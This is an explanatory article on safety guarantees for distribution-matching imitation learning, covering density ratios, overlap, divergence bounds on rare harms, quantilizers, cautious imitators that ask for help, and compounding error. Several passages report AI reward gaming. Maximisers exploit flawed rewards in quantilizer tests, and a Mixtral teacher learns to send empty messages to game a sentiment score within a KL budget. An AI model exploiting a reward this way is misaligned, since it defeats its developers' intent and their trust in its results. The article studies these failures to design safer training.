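# Limited overlap and the safety guarantees of distribution-matching imitation learning

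## What does it mean to match a demonstration distribution, and what is overlap?

In imitation learning, developers record a demonstrator, such as a person steering a robot arm or an older controller that already does the job, and fit a new decision rule to the recordings instead of writing down a reward for the machine to maximise. Distribution-matching imitation learning adjusts the new rule until situations and actions occur about as often as they do in the demonstrations. Overlap is the extent to which the demonstrations contain the situations that the trained system will encounter. The method uses the ratio between frequencies under the new rule and in the demonstrations, and this ratio is unreliable where the demonstrations contain few or no examples. Dangerous situations are often missing because careful demonstrators avoid them.

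### States, actions and how often they occur

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, its current situation (such as a robot's position or the text of a conversation so far), and it picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of picking action a in state s. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory.

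Counting how often a policy visits each state-action pair means averaging over a run that may have no natural end. The standard device is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes each step count a little less than the one before it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted state-action distribution as

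d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call the result the policy's statistical "footprint". The choice of γ matters for safety. With γ = 0.99, the first step has a weight of 0.01 and the step 500 places later has a weight of about 0.00007, so a hazard that a robot meets only late in a run barely affects the distribution, however severe it is.

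The demonstration distribution, d_D, describes how often the demonstrator visits each state, and the learned distribution, d_L, does the same for the trained policy. In both, the frequency of a state must equal the share of runs that start there plus the discounted share that arrives from earlier states. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) compares this constraint to traffic on a road network. Changing one of a policy's actions therefore changes the frequencies of all the states that follow.

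### Copying actions, or matching the whole distribution

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. If the policy outputs probabilities, training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs. This average covers only states the demonstrator visited, but in deployment the policy's own actions determine which states come next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations absent from the training data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this mismatch between training and deployment, called covariate shift, among the main obstacles to trusting a cloned policy.

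Distribution matching includes the states a policy visits in the objective. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) state the goal as finding the policy whose visitation distribution, d_L, is closest to the expert's under a chosen divergence. A policy that copies the demonstrated actions well but drifts into unfamiliar states scores badly on this objective. Because d_L depends on where the policy goes, training usually needs a simulator or interaction with the real environment.

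*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) concludes that matching state frequencies contributed most to the advantage of successful matching methods over cloning. Those methods differed from cloning in two ways. They matched state frequencies as well as actions, and they used a different divergence. To separate the effects of these differences, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu built a matching method that kept cloning's direction of divergence but applied it to the full state-action distribution. They compared it with cloning and an established matching method on simulated control tasks, varying the number of demonstrations. The result comes from simulated bodies with plenty of practice runs, and it concerns task performance, not the avoidance of rare harms.

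Given unlimited data and a perfect fit, cloning and matching produce the same policy. Dividing the footprint d(s, a) by d(s), the total frequency of state s, gives that policy: π(a|s) = d(s, a)/d(s). This works only where d(s) is above zero, so demonstrations don't determine what to do in a state the demonstrator never enters. That is harmless as long as the learned policy never enters it either, which an exact match ensures but an approximate match does not.

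### The weight

A hypothetical robot moves through three regions, each treated as a single state-action pair. The demonstrator is on open path at nearly every step and at a dangerous edge on one step in a thousand. The learned policy behaves much the same, but it visits the edge on one step in fifty.

| Region | Demonstrations, d_D | Learned policy, d_L | Weight, w = d_L/d_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | 0.899 | 0.85 | 0.945 |
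| Narrow passage | 0.100 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Dangerous edge | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 |

The last column is the density ratio, or weight: how many times more often the learned policy visits a place than the demonstrator does. Its use is to answer questions about the learned policy from demonstration data alone. For any quantity h(s, a), such as a cost or an indicator of harm,

Σ d_L h = Σ d_D (d_L/d_D) h = Σ d_D w h.

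The left side is the average of h over the learned policy's behaviour, and the right side is an average over the demonstrations in which each step counts w times. If h equals 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere, the right side is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, which is the learned policy's true rate of edge visits. Everything in that answer depends on one demonstration step in a thousand. (Much of the imitation literature, Chirra and colleagues included, works with the inverse ratio d_D/d_L. At the edge that ratio is 0.05.)

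A weight can become large in two ways, because it splits into two factors:

w(s, a) = [d_L(s)/d_D(s)] × [π_L(a|s)/π_D(a|s)].

The first factor is large where the learned policy reaches a state more often than the demonstrator did. The second is large where the policy picks an action that the demonstrator rarely picked in that state. A robot can choose much as the demonstrator would in every state, keeping the second factor ordinary, and still have very large weights because it reaches states the demonstrator rarely visited.

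### Missing support and thin overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives positive probability. The one-line identity above needs the support of d_D to contain the support of d_L, and Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey that runs from molecular simulation to language models, distinguish two ways in which real data fall short. With missing support, the learned policy reaches places that the data distribution never reaches. The weight there would be a positive number divided by zero, so it does not exist. With thin overlap, the data distribution reaches every such place, but some of them so rarely that the weights are huge. (The survey adds a third level for whole trajectories, where two processes can concentrate on entirely separate sets of paths even though they visit the same states.)

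In their survey, Chen and colleagues use "thin overlap" only for weights with no upper limit. With three regions there is always a largest weight, here 20, so the robot's overlap is strong by this strict definition. But a finite dataset can still miss the edge entirely. Among 1,000 independent demonstration steps, one on average comes from the edge, and the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. This case therefore also counts as thin overlap in the practical sense.

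Suppose instead that the demonstrator never goes near the edge, and spends 0.900 of the time on open path and 0.100 in the passage. The two remaining weights, 0.944 and 1.3, look normal, but reweighting the demonstrations gives an edge rate of exactly zero when the true rate is still 0.02. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, whereas under thin overlap they eventually would, because some would include edge steps. The survey describes confusing thin overlap with missing overlap as a common misdiagnosis, because a method for controlling large weights can steady a noisy estimate but cannot supply an answer that the data do not determine.

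Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, encountered this problem long ago and calls the required condition positivity. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, a tutorial for applied researchers, explains it as the requirement that every kind of person in a study could plausibly have ended up either treated or untreated. If kinds of people correspond to states and treatments to actions, positivity is a condition on the second factor of the weight. Evaluating one particular policy requires less, because each action needs a positive probability only among the people to whom the policy would assign it, as Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) point out in *Positivity*.

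The same three epidemiologists distinguish two kinds of positivity, much like the distinction between missing support and thin data. Deterministic positivity requires that the action have a real chance of occurring in a given group in the population, while stochastic positivity requires that it actually occurred in that group in the sample. If deterministic positivity fails, the effect is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not settle it. If only stochastic positivity fails, the effect is identifiable but hard to estimate. Their invented dataset has a subgroup of 15 people, all treated. They could come from a population where such people are always treated, or from one where such people go untreated 1% of the time. Fifteen people from the second population would all be treated about 86% of the time, so it takes background knowledge to tell which population they came from.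 A robot's developers have the same problem when a log contains no edge visits, because they need to know whether the demonstrator could not reach the edge, chose not to, or just happened not to during the recording.

Reinforcement learning theory uses the term coverage and measures it with a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of the target policy's footprint to the data distribution. The monograph by Chen and colleagues defines the coefficient for the optimal policy, because the theory mostly concerns learning to act well from old data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the coefficient is small, the data have reasonable support everywhere that policy goes. If the learned policy is used instead, the robot's coefficient is 20. Basic positivity and concentrability both fail when support is missing, but the terms are not quite interchangeable,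 because basic positivity is a yes-or-no condition on actions, whereas concentrability is a number that covers both states and actions.

### Four measures of the gap

Distribution matching needs a single number that measures how far apart d_L and d_D are. The candidate measures are all zero when the distributions are identical, but they have little else in common and differ most in how they treat missing support.

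Total variation adds up the differences and halves them:

TV = ½ Σ |d_L − d_D|.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it is the natural starting point for bounding the probability of dangerous events. For the robot, it is ½(0.049 + 0.030 + 0.019) = 0.049. Total variation never exceeds 1 and stays well defined when support is missing. Probability in an uncovered region counts the same as any other discrepancy of that size.

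The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the learned policy to the demonstrations averages the logarithm of the weight over the learned policy's behaviour:

KL(d_L ‖ d_D) = Σ d_L log(d_L/d_D).

With natural logarithms, the three regions contribute −0.048, 0.034 and 0.060, which sum to 0.046. If the learned policy goes anywhere the demonstrations never go, this divergence is infinite.

Swapping the roles gives a different quantity:

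KL(d_D ‖ d_L) = Σ d_D log(d_D/d_L).

For the robot, KL(d_D ‖ d_L) is 0.021. It becomes infinite when the learned policy never visits some place that the demonstrator does visit, but stays finite when the learned policy strays into places without demonstrations. The edge's term in this sum is negative (−0.003), so the extra visits there raise the divergence only by taking time away from the open path. Behavioural cloning minimises this direction, applied to actions within the demonstrated states. Ghasemipour and colleagues call this direction mode-covering and the reverse, KL(d_L ‖ d_D), mode-seeking. Minimising the first pushes a policy to cover everything the demonstrator did, even if it also does some things the demonstrator never did, while minimising the second pushes it to stay where demonstrations are plentiful, even if it leaves some of them out. The second is more useful for keeping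 a robot off the edge.

The chi-square divergence squares the departure of the weight from 1:

χ²(d_L ‖ d_D) = Σ d_D (w − 1)² = Σ d_D w² − 1.

The chi-square divergence is also infinite when the learned policy leaves the support of the demonstrations. It equals the variance of the weights over the demonstrations, because their average is 1. A trajectory's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The edge contributes 0.361 of the robot's chi-square divergence of 0.373, while it contributes less than a fifth of the total variation distance.

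The two versions of the robot's demonstrations compare as follows.

| Measure | Demonstrator at the edge 0.001 of the time | Demonstrator never at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| KL(d_L ‖ d_D) | 0.046 | infinite |
| KL(d_D ‖ d_L) | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Chi-square(d_L ‖ d_D) | 0.373 | infinite |

Losing every demonstration of the dangerous region changes total variation by only a thousandth. An infinite divergence makes the problem visible but is awkward to train on. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a widely used matching method, instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. But this divergence levels off once the distributions barely overlap. Zhu and colleagues note that the training signal can then nearly vanish, typically early in training, when the learner still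 visits states that the expert never saw.

Three of the measures satisfy a standard inequality, 2 TV² ≤ KL(d_L ‖ d_D) ≤ χ²(d_L ‖ d_D). For the robot, the values are 0.005 ≤ 0.046 ≤ 0.373. A small chi-square therefore guarantees a small total variation. The converse is false, because a total variation of 0.049 is compatible with a chi-square of any size above a small minimum, including an infinite one.

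## What does a close match promise about dangerous events?

Let A be the unsafe region, the set of state-action pairs in which harm occurs or is likely. A careful demonstrator spends little time there, so d_D(A) is small. When the two distributions are close, the largest possible value of d_L(A), the learned policy's share of time in A, depends heavily on how closeness is measured. For the robot, A is the dangerous edge, with d_D(A) = 0.001 and d_L(A) = 0.02.

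### Four upper bounds

The probabilities of A under the two distributions can differ by at most the total variation, so

d_L(A) ≤ d_D(A) + TV.

For the robot this gives 0.001 + 0.049 = 0.050.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns this into a bound for anyone who knows only the KL divergence:

d_L(A) ≤ d_D(A) + √(KL(d_L ‖ d_D)/2).

The resulting bound is 0.153, which is three times looser. Most of the looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality, because KL itself is quite sensitive to rare events. Merging all the states into two outcomes, A and everything else, cannot increase the divergence. So p = d_L(A) and q = d_D(A) must satisfy p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(d_L ‖ d_D), and the largest p that does so is 0.0217.

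The chi-square bound starts from an identity. Write 1_A for the function that equals 1 inside A and 0 outside. Then

d_L(A) − d_D(A) = Σ d_D (w − 1)(1_A − d_D(A)).

Subtracting the constant d_D(A) in the last bracket changes nothing, because w − 1 averages to zero over the demonstrations. The right side is a covariance, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a covariance to the product of the two standard deviations. Here those are √χ² and √(d_D(A)(1 − d_D(A))), so

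d_L(A) ≤ d_D(A) + √(χ²(d_L ‖ d_D) · d_D(A)(1 − d_D(A))).

With a chi-square of 0.373, the limit is 0.0203.

Finally, suppose the weight never exceeds a constant C. Summing d_D w over A then gives

d_L(A) ≤ C · d_D(A),

which is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, exactly the true rate. The cap is exact here because the edge happens to be where the weight is largest. For the narrow passage, where the robot spends 0.13 of its time and the demonstrator 0.10, the same cap gives a useless limit of 2, while total variation gives 0.149.

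### Additive and multiplicative guarantees

The total variation and Pinsker bounds add a fixed allowance to the demonstrator's rate, and the allowance stays the same however rare the event is. The cap multiplies the demonstrator's rate, so a rarer event gets a lower limit. Keeping the robot's divergences and its cap of 20, but making the unsafe region a thousand times rarer under the demonstrator, separates the bounds:

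| Bound | Demonstrator in A one step in a thousand | Demonstrator in A one step in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| KL through Pinsker | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| KL with two outcomes | 0.0217 | 0.0060 |
| Chi-square | 0.0203 | 0.0006 |
| Weight at most 20 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

The chi-square limit shrinks with the square root of the demonstrator's rate, while the two-outcome KL limit shrinks only about as fast as one over the logarithm of that rate. To certify a rate near one in a million through total variation, developers would need the total variation itself to be that small, even though it also counts every harmless difference, such as a slightly different walking speed on the open path.

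Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when an agent maximises a reward while staying within a total variation limit of a trusted policy, the only actions whose probability rises are those that are optimal for the reward. If the reward is flawed and its optimal actions are harmful, every increase in probability goes to a harmful action, and these increases can use up the whole limit, even when the trusted policy is perfectly safe. A policy trained only to imitate has no such reward, and its errors may be mostly harmless, but the total variation distance can't be used to tell whether they are.

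Both kinds of bound extend to cumulative cost. As Chirra and colleagues note, the expected discounted sum of any function of states and actions equals its average under the discounted distribution, divided by 1 − γ. Write J for the expected discounted cost of a run. If the cost per step lies between 0 and c_max, then

J_L ≤ J_D + c_max · TV/(1 − γ),

and if the weight never exceeds C, then J_L ≤ C · J_D for any cost that is never negative. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for each step at the edge, the demonstrator's expected cost is 0.1 and the learned policy's is 2. The additive limit is 5 and the multiplicative limit is 2. The additive version also needs a worst possible cost, which is hard to name for a catastrophe.

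These quantities are shares of discounted time, so even a small one can mean a substantial chance of disaster in a run. A single visit to the edge within the first hundred steps adds at least 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.0037, to that run's share. A policy with an average share of 0.001 could reach the edge within a hundred steps in up to 27% of runs. If one visit is fatal, the relevant number is the chance of ever entering A, and the comparison should be between distributions over whole trajectories.

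### Which objectives penalise leaving the demonstrations

If KL(d_L ‖ d_D) is finite, the learned policy never goes where the demonstrator never goes, whereas KL(d_D ‖ d_L) only limits the time it spends there. If the demonstrator never enters A and KL(d_D ‖ d_L) is ε, the learned policy can spend up to a fraction 1 − e^(−ε) of its time in A. In the version of the example where the demonstrator never visits the edge, ε is 0.025, so the learned policy could spend up to about 2.5% of its time there.

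The difference carries over to training. Adversarial imitation methods train a classifier to estimate the density ratio, convert the ratio into a reward, and then improve the policy on that reward. Chirra and colleagues list the reward that follows from each divergence. Rewritten in terms of w and applied to the robot with a perfectly estimated ratio, three of them are:

| Divergence | Reward | Open path | Edge | Limit as demonstrations vanish |
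|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(d_L ‖ d_D) | −log w | 0.06 | −3.0 | minus infinity |
| KL(d_D ‖ d_L) | (log w)/w | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + 1/w) | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0 |

Only KL(d_L ‖ d_D) gives a penalty that grows without limit. Under KL(d_D ‖ d_L), the robot at this stage of training gets more reward at the edge than on the open path, because it is penalised for visiting the open path less than the demonstrator does. The reward changes as the policy changes, so the robot will not necessarily settle at the edge, but the reward contains no penalty for entering a place without demonstrations. Jensen–Shannon gives such places zero, its lowest reward, which discourages visits only as much as other places give more reward. Even the unlimited penalty depends on a correct ratio, but a real classifier returns a finite guess where it has seen no demonstrations.

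### Quantilizers

A cap on the weight keeps rare harms rare, so one approach to safety is to build the cap into the decision rule. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a rule, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

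An action inside the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and an action outside it gets probability zero. The weight is therefore at most 1/q, and so is the ratio of expected costs, for any cost that is never negative, even if nobody knows what the cost is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a thousand of a person's plans would take the robot to the edge, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 chooses such a plan at most one time in fifty.

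*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the assumptions behind the theorem. The designer's true reward is the sum of an explicit reward U, which is available to the system, and a hidden reward I. The trusted distribution must have an average hidden reward of at least −k, which means the demonstrations mostly satisfy the requirements the designer forgot to specify. If I is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected U minus k/q. No strategy with the same maximum weight has a better guarantee. If a strategy gives any probability to an action outside the trusted distribution's support, its expected true reward has no lower bound.

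The guarantee weakens if actions can have hidden benefits. Suppose the hidden reward I can be as high as c. If every action the quantilizer discards has that benefit, the actions it keeps could average as low as −(k + (1 − q)c)/q and still satisfy the assumption about the trusted distribution. If the hidden reward has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. The essay *when to use quantilization* argues that this unlimited case is the right model for a fully autonomous system with wide effects, and that Taylor's assumption may suit narrower tasks.

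A comment under the online explainer *explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer by drawing N actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best. This also caps each action's probability at N times its trusted probability, because the chance that the action appears among the N draws is no higher than that. Maximising a reward minus a penalty for unusual actions gives no such cap. As Carey points out, it can select one action with certainty, and when there is a continuum of actions, that action had a trusted probability of zero.

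The cap also depends on what counts as one decision. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system draws from the top half at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If it instead draws once from the top half of complete plans, any plan becomes at most twice as likely. A cap at each step is enough when harms add up step by step, but many accidents happen only through a combination of moves that are ordinary on their own.

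Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, building them by cloning only the human runs that scored best on the flawed reward. In all three tasks, systems that maximised the flawed reward exploited it and did worse on the true reward than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on a hopping task with 3,835 runs, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the theorem's conditions. Carey notes that the quantilizers saw only samples of the trusted distribution and copied the top fraction imperfectly, while the theorem concerns an exact draw. With q = 0.01, the top fraction of 3,835 runs is about 38 runs, too few to show much about an accident that happens once in a thousand.

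### Imitation that defers when unsure

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution to draw from, and developers usually have only recordings. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help while it learns. The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it observes the demonstrator's choices. At each step it forms a top set of every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as likely. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder, θ, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

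If the true demonstrator is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. With probability θ, it asks for help and the demonstrator chooses, so an action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. The weight at each step is therefore at most 2, and it approaches 1 as the models come to agree and queries become rarer.

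Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is finite. Queries become rare but may never stop, and the factors of 1 + θ multiply over time, so a complete run has no fixed cap. Their main theorem gives a weaker guarantee. Let p be the probability of a bad event within t steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true demonstrator stays in the top set, is at most

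t²s / [log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

Here s = m α⁻³ (24/b + 12), where m is the number of actions and b is the prior probability that the imitator assigned to the true demonstrator. The bound goes to zero as p does, and an event that is impossible under the demonstrator is also impossible under the imitator as long as the true demonstrator is in the top set.

The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. It also assumes fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Unlike earlier theory, it does not require an environment that restarts after mistakes.

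The bound is far too loose to use in practice. With two actions, b = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound for a run of 1,000 steps falls below 1 only when p is smaller than about 10^(−34,000). The true demonstrator can also drop out of the top set with probability up to α/b, which is 10% here and must be added to the bound. Reducing that 10% to one in a million means dividing α by 100,000, which multiplies s by 10¹⁵.

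The imitator did much better in a small simulation than the theorem guarantees. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had it stand in for a travel agent whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop fitting their tastes. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The imitator's list of about half a million models included the true agent, so the simulation did not test the assumption most likely to fail, which is that the list includes the true agent.

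### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

Developers of language models often train a system to maximise a reward while limiting its KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text. This limits the system's distance from the imitator, but the safety argument depends on its distance from the people being imitated. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that the difference between these two distances can be unlimited. Suppose the demonstrator never goes to the edge, and a learned imitator goes there with probability 0.001. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator is about 0.001. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. Capping the weight relative to the imitator at 20 allows a policy to visit the edge up to 2% of the time, because the cap multiplies the imitator's error.

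Their main theorem explains why a good imitator would make such errors. It concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and assigns higher prior probability to those with shorter programs. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until an unprecedented event occurs, then pursues the highest reward. No past data can distinguish the twins, so their relative probability depends only on the extra program length, Δ bits. The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). A system trained on the reward can adopt that behaviour once the event occurs, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits, however long the behaviour continues. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows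 more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as both teacher and student. They trained the teacher to produce positive sentiment in the student's replies, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for a whole conversation. The teacher learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student scored a neutral 0.5. It used most of its budget on switching to silence early on, and staying silent then added little KL. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows a system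 amplifying a simple behaviour that its imitator had not ruled out, but it doesn't establish that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem's full argument requires.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring closeness to the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the cautious imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Any policy within a KL budget for the imitator is therefore also within that budget for the demonstrator. The drawback is that the system must sometimes stop and ask for help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also knew of no tractable way to approximate the cautious imitator, and they were reluctant to endorse using an ensemble of models instead where catastrophe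 is possible.

The objection applies to systems that optimise a reward on top of an imitator. When an imitator only samples from its own predictions, a behaviour it assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000 happens about that often. This is consistent with the more optimistic view of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which answers six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival and concludes that each is flawed. Adversarial imitation falls between the two cases because it optimises a policy against a learned reward, which may contain errors that the policy can exploit.

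### Assumptions behind every guarantee

All of these results start from the demonstrator's rate of harm. If the demonstrator is at the edge one step in a thousand, a perfectly matched policy is too. If the demonstrator relied on luck, or on a colleague who stepped in, the learned policy takes the same risks without that help.

The state description must also include everything that affects the danger. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the narrow passage only when the floor is dry, but the log does not record whether the floor is wet or dry. The robot could spend the same 10% of its time in the passage as the demonstrator, with a weight of exactly 1, and still cross when the floor is wet. The bounds apply to harm only if the chance of harm in each recorded state-action pair is the same for the robot and the demonstrator.

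Finally, the match has to hold for the true distributions in the place where the robot works. A simulator can give the wrong d_L, and a policy may reach different places in a new building. Estimating d_D from a sample can also introduce error. After 1,000 independent demonstration steps without an edge visit, the demonstrator's true rate could still be as high as 0.003 at 95% confidence, so a cap of 20 would only limit the policy's rate to 0.06. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a million with the same cap and confidence level, developers would need about 60 million independent steps without an edge visit.

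## What happens when the learned policy leaves the demonstrated states?

The guarantees above take the gap between the learned and demonstration distributions as given, but much of that gap comes from the learned policy's own mistakes. If the robot steers slightly wrong on the open path, it may end up nearer the edge than the demonstrator usually went. It has had little or no training there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which can carry it further out. This is called compounding error.

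### From one mistake to many

Let T be the number of steps in a run, called the horizon. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A test on held-out demonstrations measures this ε. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out informally what it can lead to. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy is lost from then on, and every lost step costs 1, that mistake costs T − t + 1. The expected cost is

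Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1, …, T,

which is never more than T²ε. With ε = 0.001, a run of 100 steps loses about 4.9 of them on average, and a run of 1,000 steps loses about 368. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 1.

The general bound appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. For any cost between 0 and 1 per step,

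J_L ≤ J_D + T²ε,

where J is now the expected total cost over T steps, without discounting. One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

A policy can also have a low ε despite having learned the wrong rule. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car driven by a cloned policy that takes its own previous action as an input. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so repeating the last action predicts the recordings very well. On the road, the car brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking.

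### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects training data in the states the policy reaches. Developers train a policy on the demonstrations and run it. The expert then labels each visited state with the action they would have taken. The developers add the labeled states to the dataset, retrain on all of it and repeat. In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so that the dataset doesn't fill up with states that a better policy would never reach.

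The best policy in the resulting sequence satisfies

J_L ≤ J_D + uTε_N + O(1).

Here ε_N is the lowest average error any single policy available to the learner could achieve over the states visited in the N training rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. The result assumes unlimited samples in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

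If the expert could steer the robot back within three steps, u is about 3 and the excess cost grows linearly with the horizon. If the mistake sends the robot over the edge, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. DAgger also has a practical drawback near danger, because it gets labels only for states the robot has already reached, whereas the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda asks for help before it acts.

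### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner reaches. Their analysis assumes unlimited data.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. More data drives ε to zero, and the learned policy never leaves the demonstrated states, so it doesn't matter that other states have no demonstrations.

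In the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", the learner can't represent the demonstrator exactly, so some error remains however much data there is. But the learned policy visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. Cloning then satisfies

J_L ≤ J_D + min(TCuε, T²ε).

T, u and ε have the same meanings as before, with ε again measured on the demonstrator's states. C is an upper bound on the state part of the weight, d_L(s)/d_D(s). It appears because a learner with an error rate of ε on the demonstrator's states can have an error rate as high as Cε on its own. Suppose the robot always picks the wrong action at the edge and the right one everywhere else. The demonstrator is at the edge on one step in a thousand, so ε is 0.001. The robot is there on one step in fifty, so it errs on 2% of its own steps, which is 20 times ε.

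For a run of 100 steps with u = 1, the two terms in the minimum are 2 and 10, so the cap on the weight makes the guarantee five times tighter. With u = 5, both terms are 10 and the cap makes no difference. In general, the cap helps only while C times u is below T, so good coverage tightens the guarantee less when mistakes do more harm.

Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find which states the learner visits and reweighting the demonstrations to match. This gives a bound of Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratio. The bound no longer contains C, but ε is now the reweighted error, which is 0.02 for the robot above. The gain comes from retraining, which lets a policy with limited capacity concentrate on the states it will visit.

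In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy and the state ratio has no upper limit, typically because the learner reaches states the demonstrator never visits. The recordings contain no information about how to recover from those states. Spencer and colleagues conclude that error of order T²ε is unavoidable without further queries to the demonstrator. With finite recordings, the middle regime can look the same as the hard one, because the recordings may by chance omit states the demonstrator rarely visits.

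They suspect many real problems fall in the middle regime, but found that the usual benchmarks fall in the easy one. With 25 expert trajectories, plain cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on a pole-balancing task and scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496 on a simulated walker. It did worst on a simulated four-legged body, scoring 3,353 to the expert's 4,186, with wide variation between runs. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) attribute cloning's success on simulated locomotion to deterministic physics and a narrow range of starting positions. With suitable regularisation, cloning needed only one expert trajectory. A good score on such tasks is therefore poor evidence of how a new method will behave in unfamiliar states.

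Li and colleagues also show that matching distributions does not automatically protect a learner that has only the recordings. In a finite problem with one expert trajectory, the cloning policy is the only optimum of a matching objective based on total variation. In their experiments, ValueDICE, a matching method that can train offline, behaved much like cloning. The objective contains no information about unvisited states unless the learner can try actions and see where they lead.

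### The cliff

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm, not just cloning, can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. With N demonstrated runs and |S| possible states, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected loss is at least of order |S|T²/N, capped at the maximum loss of T.

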